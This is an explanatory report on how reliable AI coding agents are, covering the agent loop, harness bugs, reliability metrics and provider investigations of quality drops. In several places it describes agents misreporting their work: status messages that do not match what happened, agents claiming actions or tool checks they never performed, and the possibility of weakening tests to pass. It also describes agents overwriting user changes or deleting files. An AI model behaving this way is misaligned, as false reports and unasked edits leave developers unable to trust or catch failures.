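# The reliability of AI coding agents in professional software work, and how developers measure it

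## What a coding agent consists of, and what "reliable enough" means

An AI coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until a task is complete. Earlier AI tools worked more like autocomplete, proposing a few lines in the open file for the programmer to accept or reject. An agent takes an instruction in plain English, finds the relevant files across the project, changes them, runs the project's tests and reports back. Professional developers took up agents quickly. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

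It is harder to establish how far those developers can rely on their agents. An agent can write wrong code, stop halfway, edit something nobody asked it to touch, or give a final report that doesn't match the files. These failures start in different parts of the system, and how much harm they do depends heavily on who checks the work.

### One task, from instruction to report

*How the agent loop works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, traces a small job through the loop behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file, judging by its name, handles logins, and the tests are small programs that check whether it behaves as intended.

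Before the model receives anything, the agent's own software builds a prompt around that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, does this. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders it may write to, any standing instructions the developer has saved, the current working directory and, last, the developer's request. The software sends the prompt to the provider's server, where the model responds with either a request for a tool call or a message for the user.

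In Anthropic's example the first response is a request to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The model itself can't run anything. The agent's software runs the command, collects the output (three failures) and sends it back. One call to the model, together with the tool actions that follow from it, makes up a turn. In the second turn the model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file. In the third it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth response contains no tool request, only a sentence: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." With no tool call left to execute, the loop ends. One complete attempt like this is a run, and the full record of its turns, tool calls and outputs is a trajectory. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from request to final message, so turn counts from different companies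 may not be comparable.)

The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the entire conversation each time, and the prompt grows with every file and test log. Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call, and a long job can fill it. The software then replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.

The other property is the stopping rule, which ends the loop when the model produces a message without a tool call, whatever state the code is in. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to working with Claude Code, gives the stopping criterion as Claude's judgement that it has finished or needs more context. In the auth.ts case, the passing test run in the trajectory is good evidence for the final sentence. But a model could output the same sentence without the second test run, or after weakening the tests instead of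 repairing the login code, and the loop would still end.

### Model, harness and serving stack

The auth.ts job depends on a model, a harness and a serving stack, and a fault in any of them can spoil it. The model is the language model whose output determines each step. The harness is the software around the model, including the prompts, tools, memory, permissions and interface. The serving stack is the provider's servers, routing and hardware that run the model and return its output.

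People usually think of model failures, such as misreading an error message or patching a symptom without fixing the bug. Harness failures can look the same to the developer. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can cap the number of tool-using turns. A cap of two would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit, however capable the model. Compaction can cause a subtler failure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A developer who typed "don't change the public functions" in the morning might see the agent change them after lunch, even though the model followed every instruction still in its prompt.

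Many parts of an agent's harness can fail. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), which sorted more than 3,800 bug reports about three such tools, lists six components: the user interface, prompt building and context management, the code that calls the model and parses its output, tool dispatch, command execution, and stored state. The design of these parts also affects how much an agent can do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which, with the model and the 169 programming tasks held fixed, changing how the harness handled a tight context window raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

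Developers have the least control over the serving stack. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model in their experiments, but could not record which build of a model the hosting company ran. They note that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. Part of the prompt also comes from the serving stack. In Bolin's account, OpenAI's server supplies the content of the top-priority system message and sets the order of the items that open the prompt.

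The layers also interact, so developers can't reliably tell which one caused a problem. Bolin reports that an early bug in Codex's support for MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools, made the harness list the tools in an inconsistent order. The model server can reuse its earlier computation only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so the changed order forced it to process the conversation again. A user would have noticed expensive and probably slow responses, and might well have blamed the servers rather than the harness.

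### The main agents in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code works in the terminal, in code editors, in a desktop app, on the web and inside automated build pipelines, and runs the same loop in each. Anthropic presented its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's Codex comes as a command-line program, a cloud service and an editor extension. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

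Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, stopped serving individual accounts on June 18, 2026, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to the Antigravity products; business subscriptions are unaffected. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is part of a larger platform with its own editor and browser agent, and Google acknowledged that the new tool would initially lack some Gemini CLI features, as Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported. Studies of Gemini CLI from before the summer therefore describe a tool that many people can no longer use.

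JetBrains found that 39% of developers use Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex, 12% Cursor, 7% the open-source agent OpenCode and 6% Antigravity. In a second report on the same survey, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and some 22% of developers put the figure above 80%. The 47% is rough, because developers gave their estimates from memory in broad brackets, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Amplifying (2026) found marks left by agents on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes that others review before merging) as of December 1. That is probably an undercount, since users can switch such marks off. Supervision is also getting looser, with human checks moving from single actions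 to the finished change, if they happen at all. Users increasingly run several Codex tasks in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier blocks risky actions instead of asking the user about each one.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can ever do it, and reliable if it does the task each time, as asked, and reports truthfully on the result. One success is enough to show capability. If Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Anthropic announced, it doesn't have to repeat the work to show that it can do it. A developer who hands an agent forty small bug fixes a week cares about reliability.

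The usual measure, the share of tasks an agent solves, falls awkwardly between the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single success rate hides most of what a user needs to know. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, they divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether repeated runs under identical conditions end the same way. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change slightly, such as when a tool times out, a data format changes, or the user writes "get auth.ts passing again" instead of "fix the failing tests". Predictability is whether the user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. Safety here means only how much harm a failure does.

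Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose one agent fixes the same eight bugs out of ten every time and always fails on the other two, while a second has a four-in-five chance on each bug. Both score 80%. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the success share $\hat{p}$ for each task, computing $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ and averaging over tasks, which gives the first agent a perfect 1 and the second 0.36. A developer can learn the first agent's limits within a week and stop giving it the two bugs it can't fix. The second agent's failures follow no such pattern, but a new attempt will often succeed if somebody notices that the previous one failed. Consistency is worth little by itself, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.

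Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of simulated customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, altered data formats and had each agent rate its own confidence afterwards. Across 24 months of model releases, reliability rose only slightly, far less than accuracy did. Agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many still gave different results when only the wording of the request changed. Calibration improved, meaning that agents that stated 80% confidence came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. On the research questions, however, agents did not get better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures. That ability matters more than calibration to a developer deciding which changes to read closely, because an agent that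 reports 80% confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated without showing which changes are likely to be wrong.

Neither benchmark consists of software work, each used a single harness, and even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones developers use now. I would not apply the measured levels to today's coding agents, but the distinctions still apply. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who worked with coding agents, found that identical runs of one agent and model differed more than the pairings of agent and model differed from one another.

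The distinction between capability and consistency becomes redundant at a success rate of 100%, because an agent that never fails is necessarily consistent. Below that, two agents with the same average can differ as much as the pair in the example, and someone still has to catch the remaining failures.

### An estimate in hours

Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on the job, and a rough calculation makes the dependence explicit. For a given kind of task, the expected gain in hours from handing it to an agent is

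$$pS - C - (1-p)\,[(1-e)R + eD]$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, the share of runs that deliver what the developer asked for. $S$ is the time a successful run saves, and $C$ is the time the developer spends checking each run, whether or not it succeeded. $R$ is the time spent on rework after the check catches a failure, $e$ is the share of failures the check misses, and $D$ is the damage, in hours, from a missed failure.

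This example uses illustrative values of $p$ = 0.8, $S$ = 3, $C$ = 0.5, $R$ = 1 and $e$ = 0.1. If an escaped failure causes 10 hours of damage, successes save an average of 2.4 hours per task, checking takes 0.5 and failures take 0.2 × (0.9 + 1), or 0.38, which leaves a gain of about 1.5 hours. If an escaped failure causes 100 hours of damage, the time lost to failures grows to 2.18 hours, and the same agent and reviewer produce a loss of about 0.3 hours per task. The break-even point is 86 hours of damage.

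The table below also covers a higher success rate, less damage and no checking, which sets $C$ to 0 and $e$ to 1.

| Hours gained per task | D = 1 | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, checked | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 80% success, unchecked | 2.2 | 0.4 | −17.6 |
| 90% success, checked | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% success, unchecked | 2.6 | 1.7 | −7.3 |

Checking an agent's work on a throwaway script wastes time if a mistake loses only an hour. If a mistake loses 100 hours, an agent with 90% success is worth having when someone reviews its work, but without review it would lose far more time than it saved. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants partly to having a human approve the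 output.

Better checking can matter more than a better agent. In the 100-hour case with 80% success, halving the share of failures that escape to 5% turns the loss into a gain of 0.7 hours, while raising the success rate to 85% gives a gain of only 0.4 hours. The definition of reliability should therefore include truthful reporting. If the agent's final message says that two tests still fail, the developer catches the failure with almost no effort, whereas a false "all tests pass" raises $e$. Predictability also matters. If the developer knew in advance which fifth of the tasks would fail and did not give those to the agent, the average gain would be 2 hours per task whatever the value of $D$.

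The damage term depends largely on what the agent can access. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit with a couple of keystrokes. According to Anthropic's documentation, these snapshots don't cover databases, outside services or deployments.

An average is a poor way to judge that last group, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying customer data may barely change the expected gain, yet few teams would accept the risk for that reason. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate, not only safety, and sets a minimum result for each before the test runs begin. For coding agents, it probably makes sense to rule out irreversible actions first, through permissions and isolated environments,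 and then apply the estimate in hours to whatever remains.

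## Bugs in the software around the model

An agent can fail at a task its model could have solved if the harness doesn't apply an edit, loses the session or waits forever for a command to finish. Zhang and colleagues, at York and Concordia universities in Canada, collected 3,864 such bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

### Collecting and sorting the reports

All three vendors have a public tracker on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where users file reports called issues. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the issues labeled as bugs and closed by December 12, 2025. They left out open issues because a closed one usually includes discussion, a resolution or confirmation that the defect was real. Two of the researchers then read each report independently and removed duplicates, reports about abandoned features, test entries by the vendors' own developers, and problems caused by users' misuse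 or configuration mistakes.

| Tool | All issues | Closed issues with a bug label | Bugs studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |
| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 |

The two readers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 in this screening. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of reports on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reader kept about 64% of the reports, the same share that survived the screening, they would agree on 54% by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on about 92%.

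Three authors then read 200 reports per tool and derived categories from them. They sorted the remaining reports into those categories, adding new ones when needed. Each bug received one type, one root cause, one symptom and one location. Zhang and colleagues give no agreement figure for this step, which takes more judgement than deciding whether a report describes a defect. They also didn't reproduce any of the bugs, and inferred locations from the reports, comments and any code snippets. The percentages are therefore approximate, and a difference of a point or two between categories means little.

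### What goes wrong, and where

Of the bugs, 67.0% are functional, meaning that a feature doesn't do its job. In Codex issue 593, for example, the agent displayed the text of a patch instead of running `apply_patch`, the command that writes the edit into the files. A developer skimming the conversation might well have thought the edit had been made.

Usability and interface bugs make up 17.9%. In Gemini CLI issue 7016, users complained that the terminal replaced part of long outputs with a count of the missing lines, and they asked for scrollbars. That is close to a feature request, so the category is loose. Compatibility bugs (7.6%) appear only in some environments. In Claude Code issue 300, a user on Ubuntu Linux had a version of Node.js, the program that runs the agent's code, that Claude Code didn't support.

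Performance bugs account for 5.9%. In Claude Code issue 336, for example, the agent reportedly ran out of memory and crashed in one codebase. Security bugs are the rarest type at 1.7%. In Claude Code issue 263, the setup instructions encouraged users to change file permissions with administrator rights, which can destabilize a system or expose critical files.

API and integration errors, which occur where the harness exchanges data with the model's server or another outside service, caused 21.4% of the bugs, and configuration and setup caused another 15.9%. The most common specific cause was a server rejecting a request with invalid structure or parameters (325 bugs), followed by trouble with logins and access keys (242). Interface faults caused 11.1%, differences between operating systems, shells and terminals 10.5%, and the model's own behaviour 10.0%. The model behaviour group includes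 80 cases in which the tool misidentified the available model or the user's subscription, which has little to do with reasoning.

Most of the common symptoms are easy to notice. Errors from the model's server or other services are the most common (18.3%), followed by problems with the terminal display or keyboard input (14.0%) and commands that fail or hang (12.7%). Some rarer symptoms are more dangerous. In 151 reports, status messages didn't match what had happened, and in 45 the agent reported actions it had never taken. A developer who sees an error message can retry, but a false status message makes the developer's check more likely to miss the failure.

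Tool invocation is the source of 37.6% of the bugs and command execution of 25.0%, so nearly 63% arise between the model's request for an action and the result that the harness sends back. In the auth.ts job, this is where the harness receives the request for `npm test`, starts the tests and collects the output. Another 16.3% of the bugs are in the user interface, 9.1% in stored state, 6.4% in the code that calls the model, and a little under 6% in prompt building.

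### What the counts can't show

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most reliability problems come from integration, configuration and usability, and not only from the model's reasoning. Their data can't show this, because they count a wrong answer as a bug only if the tool produces it consistently across prompts with the same meaning, which excludes most model mistakes. They also acknowledge that developers tend to report failures that block their work, and to tolerate or correct mediocre output rather than report it. The 10% is the model's share of reported software defects, and its share of failed tasks could be far higher.

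The counts also don't give a failure rate, because a tracker doesn't record how many sessions went well. A total of 2,343 bugs would be far worse over ten thousand sessions than over a hundred million. Removing duplicates was sensible for a catalogue, but a fault that hit thousands of users then counts the same as one that hit a single person with an unusual setup.

The bug counts also can't be used to rank the tools. Gemini CLI's tracker held twice as many issues as Codex's but contributed little more than a quarter as many bugs, mainly because only 8% of its issues were both closed and labelled as bugs, compared with 49% for Codex. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filtered by keyword instead of by label and found 4,434 bug reports for Gemini CLI, compared with the 618 that passed the label filter. That study also included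 open issues and collected data until April 2026, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap.

The collection also ended before the April 2026 faults in Claude Code, and all three tools have changed a lot since. The catalogue is probably most useful as a checklist for a team about to update its agent. Logging in, editing a file, running a slow command and resuming an old session would test most of the parts that break often.

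### Bugs that need a particular model output

The York and Concordia catalogue assigns each bug a single root cause, either the model or the harness, but some bugs depend on both. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, call these "agent-reactive" bugs. They appear only when the model produces a certain kind of output and the harness handles it badly. In Gemini CLI issue 3037, for example, the model wrote a commit message, the note saved with a code change, and put part of it between backticks. The message was valid, but the harness passed it through the shell, which runs anything between backticks as a command, and that part of the message disappeared.

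To find such cases, Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building custom agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters left 11,288 bug reports that involved a call to the model, and 3,037 of those had enough discussion to analyse. Two authors read these and identified 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive bugs. They each labelled the first 5% independently, then split the rest, so most reports were classified by only one person, although the two discussed uncertain cases.

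They sorted the 255 bugs along two axes, what the user sees and which model behaviour triggers it. The table gives the first axis.

| What the user sees | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error message in place of output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
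| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the second axis, the most common trigger is output that doesn't follow an instruction (67 bugs), followed by tool calls with unexpected values (62) and replies in a format the harness can't parse (49). The other five triggers are valid actions the harness can't complete (23), fabricated statements (20), empty replies (12), conversations that overflow the context window (11), and calls to tools or arguments that don't exist (11).

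Codex issue 13491 shows how the two sides combine:

1. A main agent has a job to divide up. Its model requests a tool call that starts a sub-agent, with an option that copies the conversation so far.
2. The harness copies the main agent's whole conversation into the sub-agent's prompt. At the end it adds a handoff message, which instructs the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task.
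3. The model now receives a long history of planning and delegating, followed by that short handoff. Its output continues the history, and it requests another sub-agent.
4. To the harness this is a valid tool call like any other, so the delegation repeats, and sub-agents start further sub-agents instead of doing the work.

Neither component is clearly at fault. The design would have worked if the model had followed the handoff message, but the harness could also have prevented the loop by sending the sub-agent only its task or by not letting sub-agents start others. Testing the harness with a model that followed the message would not have revealed the bug. Because outputs vary between runs, the bug might not recur on the next attempt.

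Silent errors, the largest group, give the user no visible sign of failure, unlike runaway delegation. In Codex issue 5957, the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the conversation grew too long and the harness compacted it into a summary that left out the edits. The model then produced a new plan, as if the work had not begun, and the agent waited for the user. No warning appeared, and the user had to compare the conversation with the files to work out what had happened. In issue 6562, Codex described a series of checks, including opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of calls to them. Of the 67 bugs that began with an unfollowed instruction, 54 were silent, as were 18 of the 20 that began with a fabricated statement.

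The harness largely determines which symptom the user gets. When the model calls a tool with an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashes (11 of 12 cases). Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, which led to a loop in 13 of 29 cases. In issue 5629, for example, its editing tool required an exact match with the existing text, and the agent kept reading the file and failing to match it until it hit a limit or the user stopped it. A crash is easy to notice and costs little, but a harness that always continues after an error can use up a lot of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and fill the conversation with failed attempts.

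Users and developers often disagree about where a fix belongs. In 168 of the 255 reports, users blamed the harness or proposed a change to it. Developers merged a harness fix for 62 reports and attributed 39 to the model. They discussed another 116 without settling where the fix belonged, and didn't engage with the remaining 38. Users wrote harness fixes for 114 of the bugs, and the projects merged 43 of those fixes.

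In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file, and the user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In issue 10828, the agent ended its turn with a message that it was continuing to work. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer answered that little could help except training the model. The developer has a point, because the loop ends at any message without a tool call, so the harness can't distinguish a premature ending from a finished job. But the harness does detect that the loop has ended, and it could display that without any improvement in the model.

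The shares in this study, like those in the larger catalogue, are not failure rates. Chen and colleagues set a different discussion threshold for each project, so the table's columns can't be used to rank the tools. Silent errors are probably undercounted, since somebody had to notice one before reporting it. The study doesn't cover Claude Code. The researchers explain that many popular agents, including Claude Code, are closed source or lack public trackers of issues and code changes, so it is impossible to follow how developers find and fix such bugs.

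### The complaint that agents lag behind models

A harness can also waste a developer's time while working as its designers intended. Software developer Michael Lynch makes this complaint in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026), a blog post from October 9. Lynch began using coding agents in February 2025 and expected them to catch up with the models within six months. Lynch now thinks the models do the hard work while the agents around them remain the bottleneck.

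Lynch's biggest complaint is task management. He asked OpenCode to add passphrase protection to a file-sharing app, a change of about 1,500 lines, and the agent split the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another. Claude Code sometimes starts sub-agents, but according to Lynch it waits for all of them to finish before moving on, and it waits through several minutes of tests before it starts drafting a commit message. Lynch also objects that agents don't delegate work to other models. An agent that has to search 50,000 lines for a simple pattern uses the expensive model it is already running, although a cheaper one would be faster, and it won't call a stronger model for a hard step.

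Two other complaints concern communication. Lynch thought a plan that Codex produced with GPT-6 Astra was a jumble of low-level design decisions with no overall structure. One night, Lynch also left an agent with a long task and went to bed. Two minutes later, it stopped to ask what to call a git branch, a separate line of work in the project's version history, and did nothing more until morning.

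These are one developer's experiences, without counts, and not all of them are evidence against the harness. The subtasks of a single feature often depend on one another. For instance, the page where a visitor types a passphrase has to match the way the server stores it. Delegation also causes failures, such as the multiplying sub-agents in Codex. The model produced both the muddled plan and the question about the branch name, although the harness made the question more disruptive by treating it like a finished job. Lynch's case is strongest on waiting and on the choice of model, because the harness controls both. Lewis's experiment, in which changing only the harness led to many more complete solutions, also supports the view that the software around a model can hold it back.

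Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have answered the post publicly. Other developers share parts of the criticism. *Stop Using OpenCode*, a critique of the harness and not of any model, reports from the source code that OpenCode discards old tool results in a way that forces the model server to repeat work.

Lynch's last complaint, that agents are useful only when they take unnecessary risks, has the most support from others. Lynch reports finding no setting to limit which files their first coding agent could access. Agents now offer some limits, and Codex's prompt, for example, lists the folders it may write to. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 public reports of file misuse across 13 agent frameworks, describes much the same trade-off. Unrestricted access can lead to corrupted data, deleted files and leaked secrets, while frequent permission prompts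 burden the user and delay the agent. The researchers propose moving the controls into the file system so that they no longer depend on the agent.

Some developers already enforce limits from outside the agent. In late 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was exploring external sandboxes, sealed environments where an agent's code can run without endangering the rest of the machine. Willison has also described getting enormous value from agents with as few restrictions as possible, while worrying deeply about the risks.

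### Flicker and memory growth

Lynch also jokes about having to free the agent's unused memory by hand, and links to a report about Claude Code. Memory growth and a flickering screen are among the longest-running complaints about terminal agents. Across all three tools, Zhang and colleagues counted 197 bugs whose main symptom was a badly drawn terminal display. Flicker doesn't damage the code, but it makes the agent's actions harder to follow, which slows checking.

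The cause is that a program can't change only part of the history a terminal keeps above the visible screen. Whenever something in that history had to change, Claude Code cleared all of it and drew everything again. Chris Lloyd, who works on the interface at Anthropic, compared the interface to a small game engine in a comment that Willison quoted in January 2026. For each frame, the software builds a description of the screen, lays it out, converts it into a grid of characters, compares that grid with the previous one and sends the differences to the terminal, all in about five milliseconds.

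By then an outside developer had written a workaround. When behnamoh (2026) posted it on the forum Hacker News as *Claude Chill*, Lloyd replied that Anthropic had just released a rewritten renderer to everyone. Lloyd said about a third of sessions would still flicker at least once, but rapid flickering would be very rare. Lloyd later added that the one-third figure depended on window height and included redraws that some terminals hide. Others in the thread still saw heavy flicker, and one complained that they had heard nothing from Anthropic since it withdrew an earlier attempt in December. Lloyd took the blame for the poor communication and said the team had widened the release slowly to avoid new regressions. The rewrite had also caused new problems, including pauses for memory clean-up that could freeze slower machines for seconds.

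Part of the memory trouble came from outside the agent. The same thread includes an account by the maker of Ghostty, a terminal program Lloyd had recommended, of a memory leak in that program. The leak dated back to at least version 1.0, but few people noticed it until Claude Code and similar programs began producing output that triggered it. One user found the terminal using 37 GB after ten days. Changing the model or the agent's settings could not have fixed the leak, so the fix had to come from Ghostty's developers, who made it.

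Anthropic's next step was a renderer that takes over the whole screen, as text editors such as vim do, and handles its own scrolling. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that it arrived on April 1, 2026 as an option users had to switch on. Anthropic's documentation from November describes it as eliminating flicker and keeping memory use flat in long conversations, because it draws only the messages in view. Anthropic still calls it a research preview, and whether a session starts with it depends on the user's setup. Some flicker can remain under common versions of tmux, a program that divides a terminal into panes, and Windows Terminal may leave fragments of old text on the screen. The defect is gone for many users, but Anthropic was still maintaining two renderers about ten months after the January rewrite.

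Other vendors had similar trouble. In November 2025 Google rebuilt the display of Gemini CLI, and Richman and Wotherspoon (2025) promised users an end to flickering screens and jumping input prompts in *Making the terminal beautiful one pixel at a time*. On Cursor's forum, a reply in the thread *Cursor chat window is flickering during work* calls the editor's flicker a known issue and suggests scrolling up slightly while the agent is working. In another thread there, *Cursor CLI stuck in endless scrolling bug*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent describes reopening a long session and having it scroll for as long as 15 minutes. The user says Claude Code had a similar bug that was fixed some time ago.

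## Drops in quality after release: what the providers' own investigations found

Most bugs in the issue trackers break one particular feature, but developers also complain that an agent does worse work than it did a month ago, although the name of its model hasn't changed. Anthropic investigated such complaints in September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI did so in October 2025. Both companies found real faults each time, though these weren't always large enough to explain the complaints.

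Developers who pin a model's name hold constant only its weights, the numbers that training produces. The provider can still change the output by moving requests to different hardware, rewriting the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities, editing the agent's standing instructions, lowering a default setting, or adding a safeguard that weakens answers on certain subjects.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

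Some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent and persistent. On September 9, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs. A technical postmortem on September 17 described three bugs, all in the serving stack.

From August 5, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for a coming version with a much larger context window. On August 29, a routine change to how the servers share load raised the percentage, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong machines and got a worse response.

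The harm was uneven because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, about one in three 50-turn runs would contain at least one bad response, and the agent would often recover from it. With fully sticky routing, about one run in 125 would be bad from start to finish and the rest would be fine. The share of bad requests is the same in both cases, but sticky routing produces a small group of very angry users and a large group who see no problem.

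The second bug was a configuration error introduced on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third bug was in token selection. For each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate piece of code draws one at random after discarding the very unlikely ones. To do that the code has to find the most probable tokens, and because the model is spread over dozens of chips, it has to compare numbers across all of them. The bug took several steps to appear:

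1. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the single most probable token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token ranked first. Engineers added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025 they deployed what they took to be a proper fix for the precision problem, and removed the workaround.
3. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The fault affected a shortcut for finding the top tokens quickly. With some batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong tokens.

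The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, and reversed the change for all three. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic took weeks to find these bugs partly because its evaluations, the test sets it uses to score its models, didn't show the drop that users were reporting. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a run with one corrupted turn could still pass. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with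 that day's load-balancing change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the team identified the problems only after numerous reports from the community.

Anthropic's main remedies were more sensitive evaluations, which it would also run continuously on its live servers, and better tools for tracing user reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, objected that the postmortem showed no ordinary unit tests, which check one function at a time, and that the remedy was simply more evaluations. Hearn has a point about the compiler fault, because a unit test comparing the shortcut's answer with the exact one across many batch sizes might have caught it without running a language model. Such a test would not have caught the routing error, in which each server worked as configured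 but received the wrong traffic.

### The Codex investigation of October 2025

OpenAI faced similar complaints after it released GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. The company saw nothing wrong in its internal use or headline metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads Codex, published the results with the Codex team. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small faults and changes in how people were using the agent, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

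The team first updated Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI staff switched to the same setup as outside customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, so that sessions would differ in fewer ways.

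To look for bad hardware, the team trained statistical models that related the share of users who kept using Codex from hour to hour to features of their requests, including the AI model, Codex version, operating system, time of day and servers. Evaluations had already raised suspicions about some older machines, which performed slightly worse. The statistical models gave some support to those suspicions, and OpenAI took the machines out of service. Retention is a crude measure of quality, since people also stop working for unrelated reasons, but it covers all users, not only those who complain.

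Compaction was a bigger factor. A growing share of sessions filled the context window and had to be compacted, and OpenAI confirmed in evaluations that performance fell with each further compaction in a session, partly because the harness could summarize its own earlier summaries. The team changed that and added a warning that long conversations make the model less accurate. The affected users did get worse results, even if the agent was no worse than before at any given conversation length.

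The file-editing tool `apply_patch` caused a rarer problem. If the model produced a patch that didn't fit the file, the harness prompted it to try again, and in some reports the model then deleted the file and wrote a new one. This gives the right result if the run finishes, but if the user interrupts it between the two steps, the file is lost.

The closest match to Anthropic's faults was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the choice of tokens so that the output fits a required format. The bug led the model to produce sequences unlike its normal output, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. In an example from Tibo, an English explanation of a C# project ends in Korean. According to OpenAI, the bug affected under 0.25% of sessions.

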